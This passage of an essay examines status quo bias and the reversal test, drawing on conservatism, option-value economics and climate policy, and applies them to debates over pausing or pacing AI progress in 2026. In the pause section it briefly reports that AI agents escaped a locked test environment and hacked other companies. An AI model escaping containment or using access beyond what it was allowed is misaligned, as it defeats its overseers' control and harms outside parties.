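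They also point out that researchers can test a treatment on a few people first. Such trials would reveal some dangers, but not those that appear only when a whole society uses the treatment. Browne and Clarke conclude that the possibility of backfiring justifies caution, and justifies opposing particular enhancements whose risks outweigh their benefits, but does not justify opposing enhancement as such. Anyone who gives this reply therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how likely a particular attempt is to fail and how bad the failure would be. The reply is stronger if the damage would be irreversible.

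### Long-established patterns

Some conservatives expect change to backfire because they think existing arrangements contain knowledge that nobody can put into words. Roache and Savulescu (2016), in *Enhancing Conservatism*, trace this attitude from Edmund Burke, who in 1790 praised reforms that followed precedent, to present-day opponents of enhancement such as Michael Sandel and Leon Kass. On this view, customs result from many generations of trial and error, in which people kept what worked, often without knowing why. So someone may be right to prefer the present arrangement even if she can't explain her preference.

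Status quo bias may be an established pattern of this sort. Janhonen argues in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that unease about change evolved because it kept people from trying untested solutions to familiar problems. If so, failing to give a reason for that unease is not decisive evidence of a mistake. Janhonen also doubts that the burden of proof should fall on those who trust the pattern, since people could equally rely on it until someone shows that it has become harmful.

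But a disposition can be useful on average and still mislead in a particular case. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may be worth having, but people should still look in the kitchen before they call the fire brigade. Janhonen accepts that the disposition may not suit every case, and compares it to a natural caution that favours slow change over rapid change. That caution is a reason to raise a parameter slowly, but it does not show that the parameter should stay where it is.

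Roache and Savulescu doubt that tradition even supports the conservatives' position. People have long valued intelligence and strength, and the wish to increase them may be part of inherited wisdom. Traditions also contain disagreements, and people change their minds. The doctor Raymond Vande Wiele objected to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) so strongly that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it. About ten years later, he became co-director of an IVF clinic.

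The philosopher Allen Buchanan raises a different problem, which Browne and Clarke discuss. A conservative who relies on unspoken wisdom has to believe that people are clever enough to recognise their own permanent limitations, and to see that tradition is a better guide than their own judgment, but not clever enough to overcome those limitations. These beliefs could both be true, but the conservative has to argue for them, and must also explain why social scientists will never learn enough about how societies work to make deliberate reform reliable.

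The argument from accumulated wisdom is strongest when a practice has lasted through many different conditions and people harmed by bad versions of it could abandon them. Slavery lasted for thousands of years because its victims could not abandon it. A practice that began only a few years ago has had little time for wisdom to accumulate.

### Parameters that depend on one another

Another answer to the test draws on Nordmann's complaint that a human being is not a set of separately adjustable parameters. He observes that most familiar technology adapts the world to human limitations, whereas enhancement would change the humans. If people have built their homes, laws and working lives around roughly their present abilities, then raising or lowering those abilities without changing anything else could make these arrangements suit them less well. Janhonen likewise argues that psychology, society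 and nature are so closely connected that examining one parameter at a time may not reveal the value of an established pattern.

A railway shows how change in either direction can be bad without any coincidence. If engineers move the rails ten centimetres further apart or closer together and leave the trains alone, the trains will come off the track. The present width is a local optimum as long as the wheels stay the same, however arbitrarily the first builders chose it. Even so, a railway with both wider track and wider trains might be better. Interdependence can explain why changing one parameter would be bad in both directions, but it does not show that changing several together would be bad.

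Browne and Clarke accept that the relationship between human biology and social organisation is complicated and can be delicate. They treat this as a practical reason for caution about large-scale enhancement, but deny that it justifies rejecting enhancement outright. That is also a fair answer to Nordmann. Someone who argues from interdependence has to say which part of social organisation would no longer suit enhanced people, and why people could not adjust it. Complexity alone would have been an equally good argument against universal schooling, which changed the abilities of whole populations.

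### Conserving what already exists

The replies so far have concerned what would happen if a parameter changed. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) holds that existing things of value also deserve some loyalty as the particular things they are. He defends a bias towards keeping them, even when something more valuable could replace them.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with a hypothetical in which Michelangelo carved *David* from a unique material and could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve only by destroying *David* and reusing the material. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone. Someone who would make the exchange treats the statue as a mere container for its beauty. Cohen also recognises personal value, which comes from a thing's relation to somebody. For example, a woman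 may not want to exchange her wedding dress for a finer one. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

Cohen applies these ideas to human nature. He would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, such as envy. He suggests that these features are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

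Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. He defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not that preference is a mistake. If raising and lowering intelligence would both damage existing ways of life, a person has some reason to reject both. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh that reason.

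Cohen's principle gives whatever exists a kind of bonus, k, so a replacement is worth making only if it is better by more than k. If people made the change and came to value the result, the bonus would eventually belong to the new state of affairs. The argument from coincidence therefore has no force against the principle. Being the present value helps to make a value a peak, so the present value does not have to fall on one by luck.

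Nebel does not try to prove that this bonus exists, but he gives an example that makes it hard to deny in some cases. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. The new children do not make up for the loss, and would not even if they were more admirable in every way than the first.

Cohen thought that Bostrom and Ord's test did not apply to his view, because the test concerns the value of consequences and he was not telling people to maximize value. Nebel disagrees, because if it is right to preserve something, a world in which people preserve it may be better for that reason. In that case, Cohen's principle affects how good the consequences are and can help someone pass the test.

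Nebel argues separately that people who think rationality is only a matter of satisfying one's own preferences cannot easily condemn a preference for the status quo. Full information would not always remove the preference, because experimenters have found it even where participants seem to have all the relevant facts. Calling it arbitrary does not help either. A preference seems arbitrary when nothing about its object counts in favour of it, but these people cannot appeal to that because they derive all reasons from preferences. Nebel may be right about private choices, such as which drink to buy, but the reversal test concerns judgements about what would be good for everyone.

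Cohen acknowledged that a large enough gain can outweigh his principle, and he held that justice always does. Pugh and colleagues add that improving a thing is different from replacing it. Cohen wanted All Souls College in Oxford to remain what it is, though not exactly *as* it is. The college has put in plumbing and electricity without losing its identity, but it would lose that identity if it built a glass tower in the middle of the main quad. A husband who takes a drug to control his pathological envy may be trying to save his marriage, which is also an existing thing of value. Drugs that slowed ageing would conserve people and their abilities for longer.

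Pugh and colleagues admit they cannot say precisely which changes respect existing value. Speed matters in some cases, but a glass tower would spoil the quad even if the builders worked slowly. A small rise in average intelligence seems more like a change to the plumbing. Cohen's principle therefore gives more support to someone who rejects radical enhancement than to someone who rejects a slight improvement. Nebel warns that people may use the principle to rationalise an existing bias. The principle gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, however long established.

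### Best where it is, or costly to move?

The replies differ in what they imply about the parameter's current value. Suppose the parameter rose slightly by accident. Someone who thinks the old value was best should want it back, but someone whose only objection is that changing the value is costly or dangerous may prefer to keep the new one, because going back would be another change.

| Reply | What it implies about the present value | What its defender should want after an accidental rise |
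|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary adaptation | It is the best value nearby | To go back |
| Interdependent parameters | It is the best value while everything else stays the same | To go back, or to adjust everything else |
| Transition costs | It may not be best, but leaving it is expensive | To stay, if people have already adapted |
| Risk | It may not be best, but leaving it could be much worse | To stay, if the results are good |
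| Backfiring | It may not be best, but attempts to change it are likely to do harm | To stay, unless there is a safe way back |

Three replies are harder to classify. Cohen's principle belongs with the replies that point to losses from the change itself, because he admits that the replacement may have greater value and asks people to count the loss of the existing thing. In Nebel's version, preserving the thing makes the outcome better, so the present state may be the best one available. Someone who appeals to long-established patterns may mean either that past generations found the best value or that nobody understands the system well enough to interfere with it. Someone who gives the person-affecting reply either denies that a change would benefit anyone who counts or treats a radical change as a harm to the person who undergoes it. Neither position depends on the present value being the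 best.

Someone who says the present value is best has to explain how it came to be so, perhaps through natural selection or interdependence. A defender who objects only that changing it would be difficult or dangerous can accept that the present value is an accident, but her reason may not last. An easier method would weaken the reply from transition costs, and a successful trial would weaken the replies from risk and backfiring.

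The legislator who wants to wait five years before allowing a more powerful AI system is giving this kind of temporary reason. She has to show that going ahead now is dangerous enough to justify the delay and that waiting five years would reduce that danger, but she does not have to show that today's systems are exactly as capable as they should be.

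## When does waiting keep options open?

Economists have worked out the theory behind the legislator's argument for waiting, mostly by studying decisions about land, factories and pollution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked when a government should put off developing wild land that it could never restore. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a parallel theory of business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

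In both theories, waiting has option value under three conditions. The outcome of acting must be uncertain, information about it must arrive in time to be used, and acting must be harder to undo than waiting.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir, and nobody could restore the valley afterwards. If it builds the dam this year, it gains 10 units of benefit that year. After that, the result depends on whether the valley contains something more valuable than a reservoir, such as a rare plant with medical uses. There is an 80% chance that it doesn't, in which case the reservoir brings a further 40 units. There is a 20% chance that it does, in which case flooding the valley causes a loss of 100. The expected value of building now is 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100, or 22.

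Leaving the valley alone forever is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours the dam. But the government could wait a year while botanists survey the valley, giving up the first year's 10. If the botanists found nothing, it would build and gain 40, and if they found the plant, it would not build. This plan is worth 0.8 × 40, or 32.

Without a survey, the government would know no more next year than it does now. It would still build, because the reservoir would have an expected value of 12, but it would have lost 10 by waiting.

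| Decision | No plant (80%) | Plant (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50 | −90 | 22 |
| Wait, learn, and build only if there is no plant | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build next year | 40 | −100 | 12 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it, which here is 32 − 12, or 20. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B₁ is the later benefit of building and B₀ is the later benefit of not building, then quasi-option value is

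E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E means the expected value. In the first term, the government learns the state and then picks the better choice. In the second, it has to pick one choice for both states. Choosing after learning can't be worse on average, so quasi-option value is never negative. It is zero if the information would not change the decision. For example, if the reservoir would bring a further 5 even when the plant was there, the government would build whatever the botanists found, and waiting for them would only cost it the first year's benefit.

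None of this depends on a dislike of risk. A government that cares only about the average result should still wait for the survey.

### What waiting costs

Building now can be the better choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the first year's benefit were 25 instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be 20, but building now would be worth 37 and waiting for the survey would still be worth 32, so the government should build. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argue that the economist A. Myrick Freeman overlooked this point when he criticised Arrow and Fisher's theory. Arrow and Fisher had themselves said that an irreversible action may be worth taking.

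Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that investors should go ahead with a project only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the valley, deferring costs 10, and the information is worth 20 because it could let the government avoid the bad state. The 40 in the good state doesn't affect this comparison, because a government that waits for the survey still gets it if there is no plant. Waiting would still be better by 10 even if the reservoir were worth 400 in the good state.

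This is no longer true if the opportunity may disappear. Suppose the only company able to build the dam might leave during the year, with probability v. Waiting is then worth 32 × (1 − v), which is less than the 22 from building now if v is above 10/32, or about 31%. If the benefit in the good state were 400, building now would be worth 310 and waiting would be worth 320 × (1 − v), so the government should build now if the chance of losing the company is above about 3%. People who expect an enormous benefit should therefore accept very little risk of missing it, unless the possible loss is enormous too.

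Firms face the same problem. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Pindyck says that investing "kills" the option to wait, so the firm should count the lost option as a cost of building now.

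If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue it would lose by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake. The usual rule, to invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost, also applies if the firm has to build now or never, as it may if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains why Dixit and Pindyck's option value differs from quasi-option value, although Fisher argued that they are the same. In the valley, quasi-option value is 20 and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 10. If the government has already decided to wait, it should be willing to pay up to 20 for the survey. If it would otherwise have to build now or never, it should be willing to pay up to 10 for the right to postpone the decision until after the survey.

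Building now is worth 22. Waiting is worth 32, which is the quasi-option value of 20 plus the 12 that the chance to build next year would be worth even without a survey. The government should therefore wait. Someone who mistakes the quasi-option value for the full value of waiting could compare 22 with 20 and wrongly build now.

### Conditions that hold only partly

The botanists might not finish in time. Suppose the chance that they do is q, and the government will build next year if it still knows nothing. Waiting is then worth 12 + 20q, which is more than the 22 from building now only if q is above 50%. The botanists might also finish but be wrong. If their report is correct with probability a, whether or not the plant is there, following it is worth 0.8 × 40a − 0.2 × 100(1 − a), or 52a − 20. Waiting for the report is therefore better than building now only if the report has at least about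 an 81% chance of being right. Someone who argues for waiting until people know more has to say what people are likely to learn, and when.

Irreversibility is also a matter of degree, and a mistake that causes a large loss can still be worth risking if people can correct it. Suppose the truth about the plant will come out within a year in any case, and engineers could then drain the reservoir and restore the valley, for a total loss of c instead of 100. Building now would be worth 42 − 0.2c, which is more than 32 if c is below 50.

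Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. A government that waits, for example, never gets back the first year's 10. So we have to compare how much each choice would limit what people can do later, rather than just show that one choice would lose something forever.

Waiting can also help without revealing which state is the true one. Engineers might spend the year designing a dam that does less damage, reducing the loss in the bad state from 100 to 40. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40, or 24, even if nobody looked for the plant. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, also distinguishes between delay that leads to a better-informed decision and delay that improves the action itself. The legislator who hopes that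 people will learn to control powerful AI is partly relying on the second benefit, which is not quasi-option value.

### When people learn only by acting

The government can learn from the survey without building a dam. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. With dependent learning, people get the information only by going ahead with the project. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast to be worth extracting.

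If the government could learn about the valley only by flooding it, it would learn nothing by waiting. Building now would then be worth 22 and waiting 12. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think it is less common in environmental decisions than independent learning. The main uncertainty is usually about the harm from development, and scientists can often study that without developing anything.

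They also ask *how much* development is needed to get the information. Suppose a small dam that floods a tenth of the valley would reveal whether the plant was there. It would earn 1 in the first year and cause a loss of 10 if the plant was there. If it wasn't, the government would flood the rest. This plan is worth 1 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10, or 31, which is almost as good as the survey and much better than building the whole dam now. So even when people can learn only by acting, a small trial may be enough, unless the harm appears only at full scale.

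Someone who stops acting may also stop learning for good. In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) studies a walker who repeatedly chooses between crossing some grass and taking a long detour. Crossing is quicker, but there may be a snake in the grass. The walker doesn't know the chance of meeting one, which is the same on every crossing. She starts with an estimate and revises it after each crossing. The detour always takes the same amount of time, and she learns nothing about the grass by taking it.

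If she knew the chance of a snake, her choice would be simple. Let G be the value of a safe crossing, D the value of the detour and B the value of a crossing on which she is bitten. She should take the detour if the chance is above (G − D)/(G − B). With made-up values of 10 for G, 8 for D and −10 for B, that threshold is 2/20, or 10%.

Because she doesn't know the chance of a bite, crossing has the added benefit that she learns about it. She may therefore be right to keep crossing for a while even when her estimate is above 10%. A safe crossing makes the grass look safer, so only a bite can make her stop. But she learns nothing from the detour, so the next day she faces the same choice with the same beliefs and takes the detour again. De Lara proves that a walker who follows the best strategy changes her behaviour at most once, from crossing to taking the detour.

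Suppose the true chance of a snake is 5%, which makes crossing the better choice. The walker crosses safely eleven times and is then bitten, so she estimates the chance at 1 in 12, or about 8%. If she is bitten again on her next crossing, her estimate rises to 2 in 13, or about 15%. If that is high enough to make her stop, she will believe it for the rest of her life. De Lara proves that whenever the true chance is below the critical value and the walker stops crossing, her final estimate is too high.

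De Lara presents this as a form of status quo bias that comes from rational behaviour. In the narrower sense used by Bostrom and Ord, it isn't a bias, because the walker made no mistake given what she knew. But she can't defend the detour as waiting for more information, because although she is free to cross on any day, nothing will ever happen to change her mind.

De Lara suggests that the countries that gave up nuclear power after the 2011 accident in Japan may have behaved like the walker. The comparison is imperfect, because reactors elsewhere kept running and everybody could learn from them. If the walker could watch other people cross the grass, her estimate might fall again and she might go back to crossing.

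Keeping things as they are can also be the least informative choice. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, consider a policymaker who is unsure whether greenhouse gases or natural causes are warming the planet. (They note that most climatologists already hold emissions mainly responsible.) Suppose both theories predict warming of 0.2 degrees per decade at present emissions. The policymaker will then learn nothing about which theory is right by keeping emissions where they are. If emissions fall by half, the greenhouse theory predicts 0.1 degrees and the natural-causes theory still predicts 0.2. If emissions rise by half, the predictions are 0.3 and 0.2.

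Raising or lowering emissions would therefore be equally informative, but van Wijnbergen and Willems recommend lowering them. If people emit more and then discover that the gases are harmful, they can't take the gases back out of the air, whereas people who cut emissions unnecessarily can increase them again. The first effects on temperature would take about ten years to appear. Van Wijnbergen and Willems cite the precedent of sulphur emissions, which governments reduced while people still disagreed about why Norwegian lakes were becoming acidic. Several years later the acidity fell, which left little doubt about the cause. In a case like this, someone who opposes both raising and lowering emissions until people know more is opposing the changes that would provide the knowledge.

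### When both choices are hard to undo

Van Wijnbergen and Willems assume that an unnecessary cut in emissions is easy to reverse. But a power company that has fitted its chimneys with equipment to remove sulphur can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In *Uncertainty, Learning, Stock Externalities and Capital Irreversibilities*, Kolstad (1996) describes the resulting dilemma. The risk of lasting damage is a reason to emit less today, but the risk of wasting money on equipment is a reason to invest less in cutting emissions, so either choice keeps one option open and closes another.

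*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example of how the balance can change. A $2 billion policy would end annual emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal probability. By an ordinary calculation, the policy's benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so it seems worth adopting now. The government could instead wait ten years and adopt it only if the damage turns out to be high. Waiting has an expected saving, because the government may never have to pay for the policy, and an expected cost, because pollution builds up in the meantime.

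| Pollutant that decays each year | Possible future damage per ton | Saving from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

In the second row, the pollutant stays in the environment longer, which is enough to reverse the decision. In the third row, the average damage is still $20 but the uncertainty is greater, which makes the case for waiting much stronger. Raising the high figure from $30 to $40 doesn't affect the comparison, because the government will adopt the policy in ten years if the damage turns out to be high. The case is stronger because the low figure falls to zero, so a government that had acted early would regret it more.

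But greater uncertainty doesn't always favour waiting. Pindyck's example concerns uncertainty about how much each ton of pollution costs society. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider uncertainty about the environment itself, and find that when this uncertainty is large enough, people should reduce emissions at once.

Building a dam is an all-or-nothing decision, but governments can choose how much to cut emissions, which makes the effect of future learning harder to predict. Several economists had argued that because greenhouse gases last so long, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions more now. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the conditions that economists had hoped would establish this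 conclusion. In an earlier working paper, Ulph and Ulph adapted a model based on empirical estimates and found that, under most assumptions, people who expect to learn more should cut emissions less now.

This can happen because the permanence of past emissions limits people's choices only if they get news so bad that they would want to take gases out of the air. If the news is less bad and the best response is to emit much less from then on, they can still do that.

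Wasted investment also mattered more in Kolstad's simulations, according to Narain and Fisher (1998) in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*. When equipment for cutting emissions had no other use, it was best to invest less in it, but the permanence of the gases was not a reason to invest more. Narain and Fisher defined both kinds of irreversibility differently and reached the opposite result. In one version of their model, higher emissions made a permanent catastrophe more likely, which strengthened the case for early cuts because emitting less reduced that risk.

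*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows more generally that the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice if information is more valuable when people have more freedom to act on it. The valley meets this condition because the survey would be useless to a government that had already flooded the land. With climate change, the more flexible choice is harder to identify. A government that delays cutting emissions keeps the option of spending its money on something else, but gradually loses the option of a lower concentration of greenhouse gases.

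Option value therefore comes from flexibility, which the status quo may or may not provide. An untouched valley stays much the same while botanists study it, so leaving it alone preserves the choice. But greenhouse gases keep accumulating during climate research, so a government that wants to keep the option of a cooler planet may have to change what it is doing now.

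## What is the status quo when the thing in question is AI progress?

AI progress, like the build-up of greenhouse gases and unlike the untouched valley, continues unless somebody stops it. Someone who wants to "leave things as they are" could therefore want to preserve today's level of capability, today's rate of improvement or the expected date of some future capability.

These wishes conflict. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 and is rising by 10 points a year, and systems at 150 could do AI research without human help.

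| What people do | Points gained in years 1, 2 and 3 | Index after three years | Reaches 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the level | 0, 0, 0 | 100 | Never |
| Halve today's rate | 5, 5, 5 | 115 | After 10 years |
| Hold today's rate | 10, 10, 10 | 130 | After 5 years |
| Let the rate double once, then hold it | 10, 20, 20 | 150 | After 3 years |
| Nothing, and the rate doubles every year | 10, 20, 40 | 170 | After 2½ years |

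Someone who asks for "no change" could mean the first, third or last row. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, doing nothing leads to the last row. Something like this seems to have begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

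So even "the present rate" could mean either today's speed or whatever speed results if nobody interferes. In the story of the poisoned water, it took a disaster to separate the present value from the result of doing nothing, but with AI the two are diverging without one.

### Holding the level fixed

To keep AI capability at its current level, people would have to stop building more capable systems. Lowering it would mean withdrawing the best systems and going back to weaker ones.

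In March 2023, the signatories of a well-known open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, as the magazine Reason reported. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, so the request was to cap AI at the level it had already reached. The pause might not have changed the rate of progress at all. *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of an online debate about pausing AI, explains that most people already expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model.

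By August 2026 systems were far more capable, and people who called for a halt wanted to stop at the new level. Zvi Mowshowitz collects several of their statements in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The researcher Geoffrey Irving did not think it rational for anyone to be doing "capabilities research at a frontier lab right now". Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta telling them to pause.

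Anyone who wants to stop AI progress here, but would not withdraw existing systems, rejects both a higher and a lower level of capability and so must explain why the current level is better than either. The legislator's opponent had this in mind when he noticed that she was content to keep today's AI. Past proposals add to the suspicion of status quo bias, because they have kept drawing the line at whatever system was the most powerful at the time. If GPT-4 was the right place to stop in 2023, the systems of 2026 ought to be too capable already. Some people accept that conclusion. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, was surprised to find "a non-trivial group" who wanted to return to the time before GPT-4 for safety reasons. They think the current level is too high, so the reversal test does not require an explanation from them, even if their proposal would be hard to carry out.

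Sanders has a better answer than saying that the present level is right. He reminded the companies of their own promises. OpenAI, for instance, had said in 2025 that it would halt development if its systems reached a "critical" level of capability, until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders thinks they have reached that level. His reason depends on a threshold rather than on the present level, so he can be held to it. If the companies crossed the threshold a year ago, he should want them to go back below it, and if it is still a year away, he should let them continue until then.

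An advocate of a halt might say instead that people have had time to find the faults of existing systems, whereas nobody has used next year's. This is a version of the reply from risk, and it doesn't require the present level to be best. It is a weaker defence of the newest systems, because people have had less time to find their faults. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Someone who cites that incident as a reason to build nothing more powerful has also given a reason to stop using those agents.

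An advocate of a halt still isn't defending the status quo in general, because she proposes the largest possible slowdown short of reversing progress. Mowshowitz describes people who want a pause as wanting to set the pace of development to zero immediately. Since the advocate thinks the present rate is too high, she doesn't have to explain why that rate is best.

### Slower, but not stopped

AI progress could slow down or speed up from its current rate, and most people who have taken a public position want one or the other.

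Amodei wants AI progress to slow but not stop. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that Anthropic has looked for a "middle way". This can sound like a rejection of both faster and slower progress, but he also says, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," while adding that progress will still seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. Since he prefers a rate between zero and the present one, the reversal test does not require him to justify the present rate.

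Amodei's best-known proposal is a compulsory wait before each new frontier model is allowed to help improve later ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that he calls this an experiment and may lengthen it, so he is not treating 14 days as the best value.

The wait interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. If every model needs that help, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. Researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. How much the wait slows progress depends on how fast progress would otherwise be. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the time between recent large improvements at three to six months, and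 at that speed a 14-day wait would make little difference. Hammond also predicted that fully automated research would produce a jump of the same size at least every 24 hours. If he is right, a 14-day wait would then cut the pace by more than 90%, assuming the jumps did not get bigger. The rule is therefore mainly a limit on acceleration, and it would prevent what the last row of the table describes without imposing what the second row describes.

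Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If so, the company's conduct is inconsistent with what its chief executive says about the pace of AI progress, but that inconsistency would not be a bias towards the present rate.

### The option to slow down later

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote only that society "may need the option to buy time", though many readers took the statement for a call to slow down. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI research, and said the world currently lacks these tools.

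The statement contains no judgement about whether today's rate of AI progress is too high, too low or about right, so nobody can fail the reversal test merely by signing it. It concerns how well people can control the rate. The signatories think this ability is too small and should grow, so they are asking for change.

The signatories' opinions about the rate differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, another signatory, has in mind a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". The fourth row of the table shows how this is possible. There the rate rises from 10 to 20 points a year and stays there, which is twice today's rate but half of what the third year's rate would have been if nobody had acted. Ball is asking for progress that is slower than he expects but faster than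 it is now, so he is not defending the present rate.

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to braking a car. He says pacing means not attaching a rocket that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least not unless the driver can turn it off. A driver can refuse both the brakes and the rocket without thinking 65 is ideal, since both would change her speed enormously and it is no great coincidence if both changes would be bad. To find out whether she needs to justify staying at 65, a critic has to ask her about small changes, such as slowing to 60 or speeding up to 70.

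### Those who want to go faster, and those who would keep the present rate

Like Amodei, people who want faster progress don't think the current rate is best, but they think it is too low rather than too high. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has pushed back against slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Under the reversal test, people must explain why the current rate is best only if they oppose both a slowdown and a speedup. Someone who wants to stay ahead of a rival would presumably welcome more speed, and so wouldn't owe that explanation.

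It is also hard to know what rate such people have in mind. Mowshowitz thinks opponents of the July statement want AI to go "fast", but expect so much less of it than the signatories do that the pace they call fast is slower than the pace the signatories call slow. If he is right, much of the disagreement is about which row of the table describes the future, and the two sides might choose the same rate if they agreed on the forecast.

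The clearest case for leaving the rate of AI progress alone is Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which opposed a moratorium on AI research when GPT-4 was the strongest model. *Pause For Thought* sums up her side of the debate as the view that "maybe we should stick with the current rate of progress". Belrose also thought sudden jumps in capability were "very scary" and believed they caused nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from what people intended). She therefore opposed a large change to the rate in either direction.

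Her explanation was that researchers make AI safe by trying things out and correcting their mistakes. If progress stopped, they could test their ideas only on models that were already fairly well behaved. In her view, researchers before 2020 had no general system to study and spent years on theories that turned out to be of little use. If progress came in sudden jumps, they would have no time to notice and correct a fault before the next jump.

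She also argued that a pause would cause the jump she feared. Most pause proposals did not cover research on computer chips, whose performance for a given price had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, better hardware alone would make AI systems run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause (four doublings) and 256 times faster after a twenty-year pause (eight doublings). Companies could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended, so the rate of AI progress would go from zero to very high.

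This is a good reason to reject both a dead stop and a sudden leap. It implies that the best rate lies somewhere in between, but that is a wide range. A reader could accept everything Belrose says about learning from mistakes and still think progress in 2023 should have been a fifth slower or faster.

Her argument may also now support slowing down. She held that gradual progress was the default and warned against spoiling it with a pause. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, gradual progress is no longer the default, and the need for time to correct mistakes becomes a reason to slow down. Belrose could still oppose any pause that governments are likely to impose, because she expects researchers to move to countries with looser rules. She also thinks a global pause would be bad even if governments could enforce it, because the institutions this requires might become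 a permanent tyranny. These are reasons to think that trying to lower the rate would do harm, but they don't show that the rate is right.

Amodei agrees with her about 2023. He says slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones; it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models are worth studying at length. His opinion of a slowdown has depended on how much people can learn from the models, rather than simply on the pace of progress at the time.

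### Two burdens of proof

At the start of her essay, Belrose hoped readers would agree that the burden of proof is on those who want a moratorium, since "we don't enforce pauses on most new technologies". Advocates would have to show that its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks.

Belrose places the burden of proof on anyone who wants the government to forbid something, whatever they think of the present rate of progress, while the reversal test places it on anyone who thinks that a higher and a lower rate would both be worse. An advocate of a moratorium may therefore have to produce a good deal of evidence about its effects, as anyone who proposes to use the force of law should, without having to explain why the present rate can't be improved on. Someone who opposes both the moratorium and going faster does have to explain that, even if the moratorium is a bad idea.

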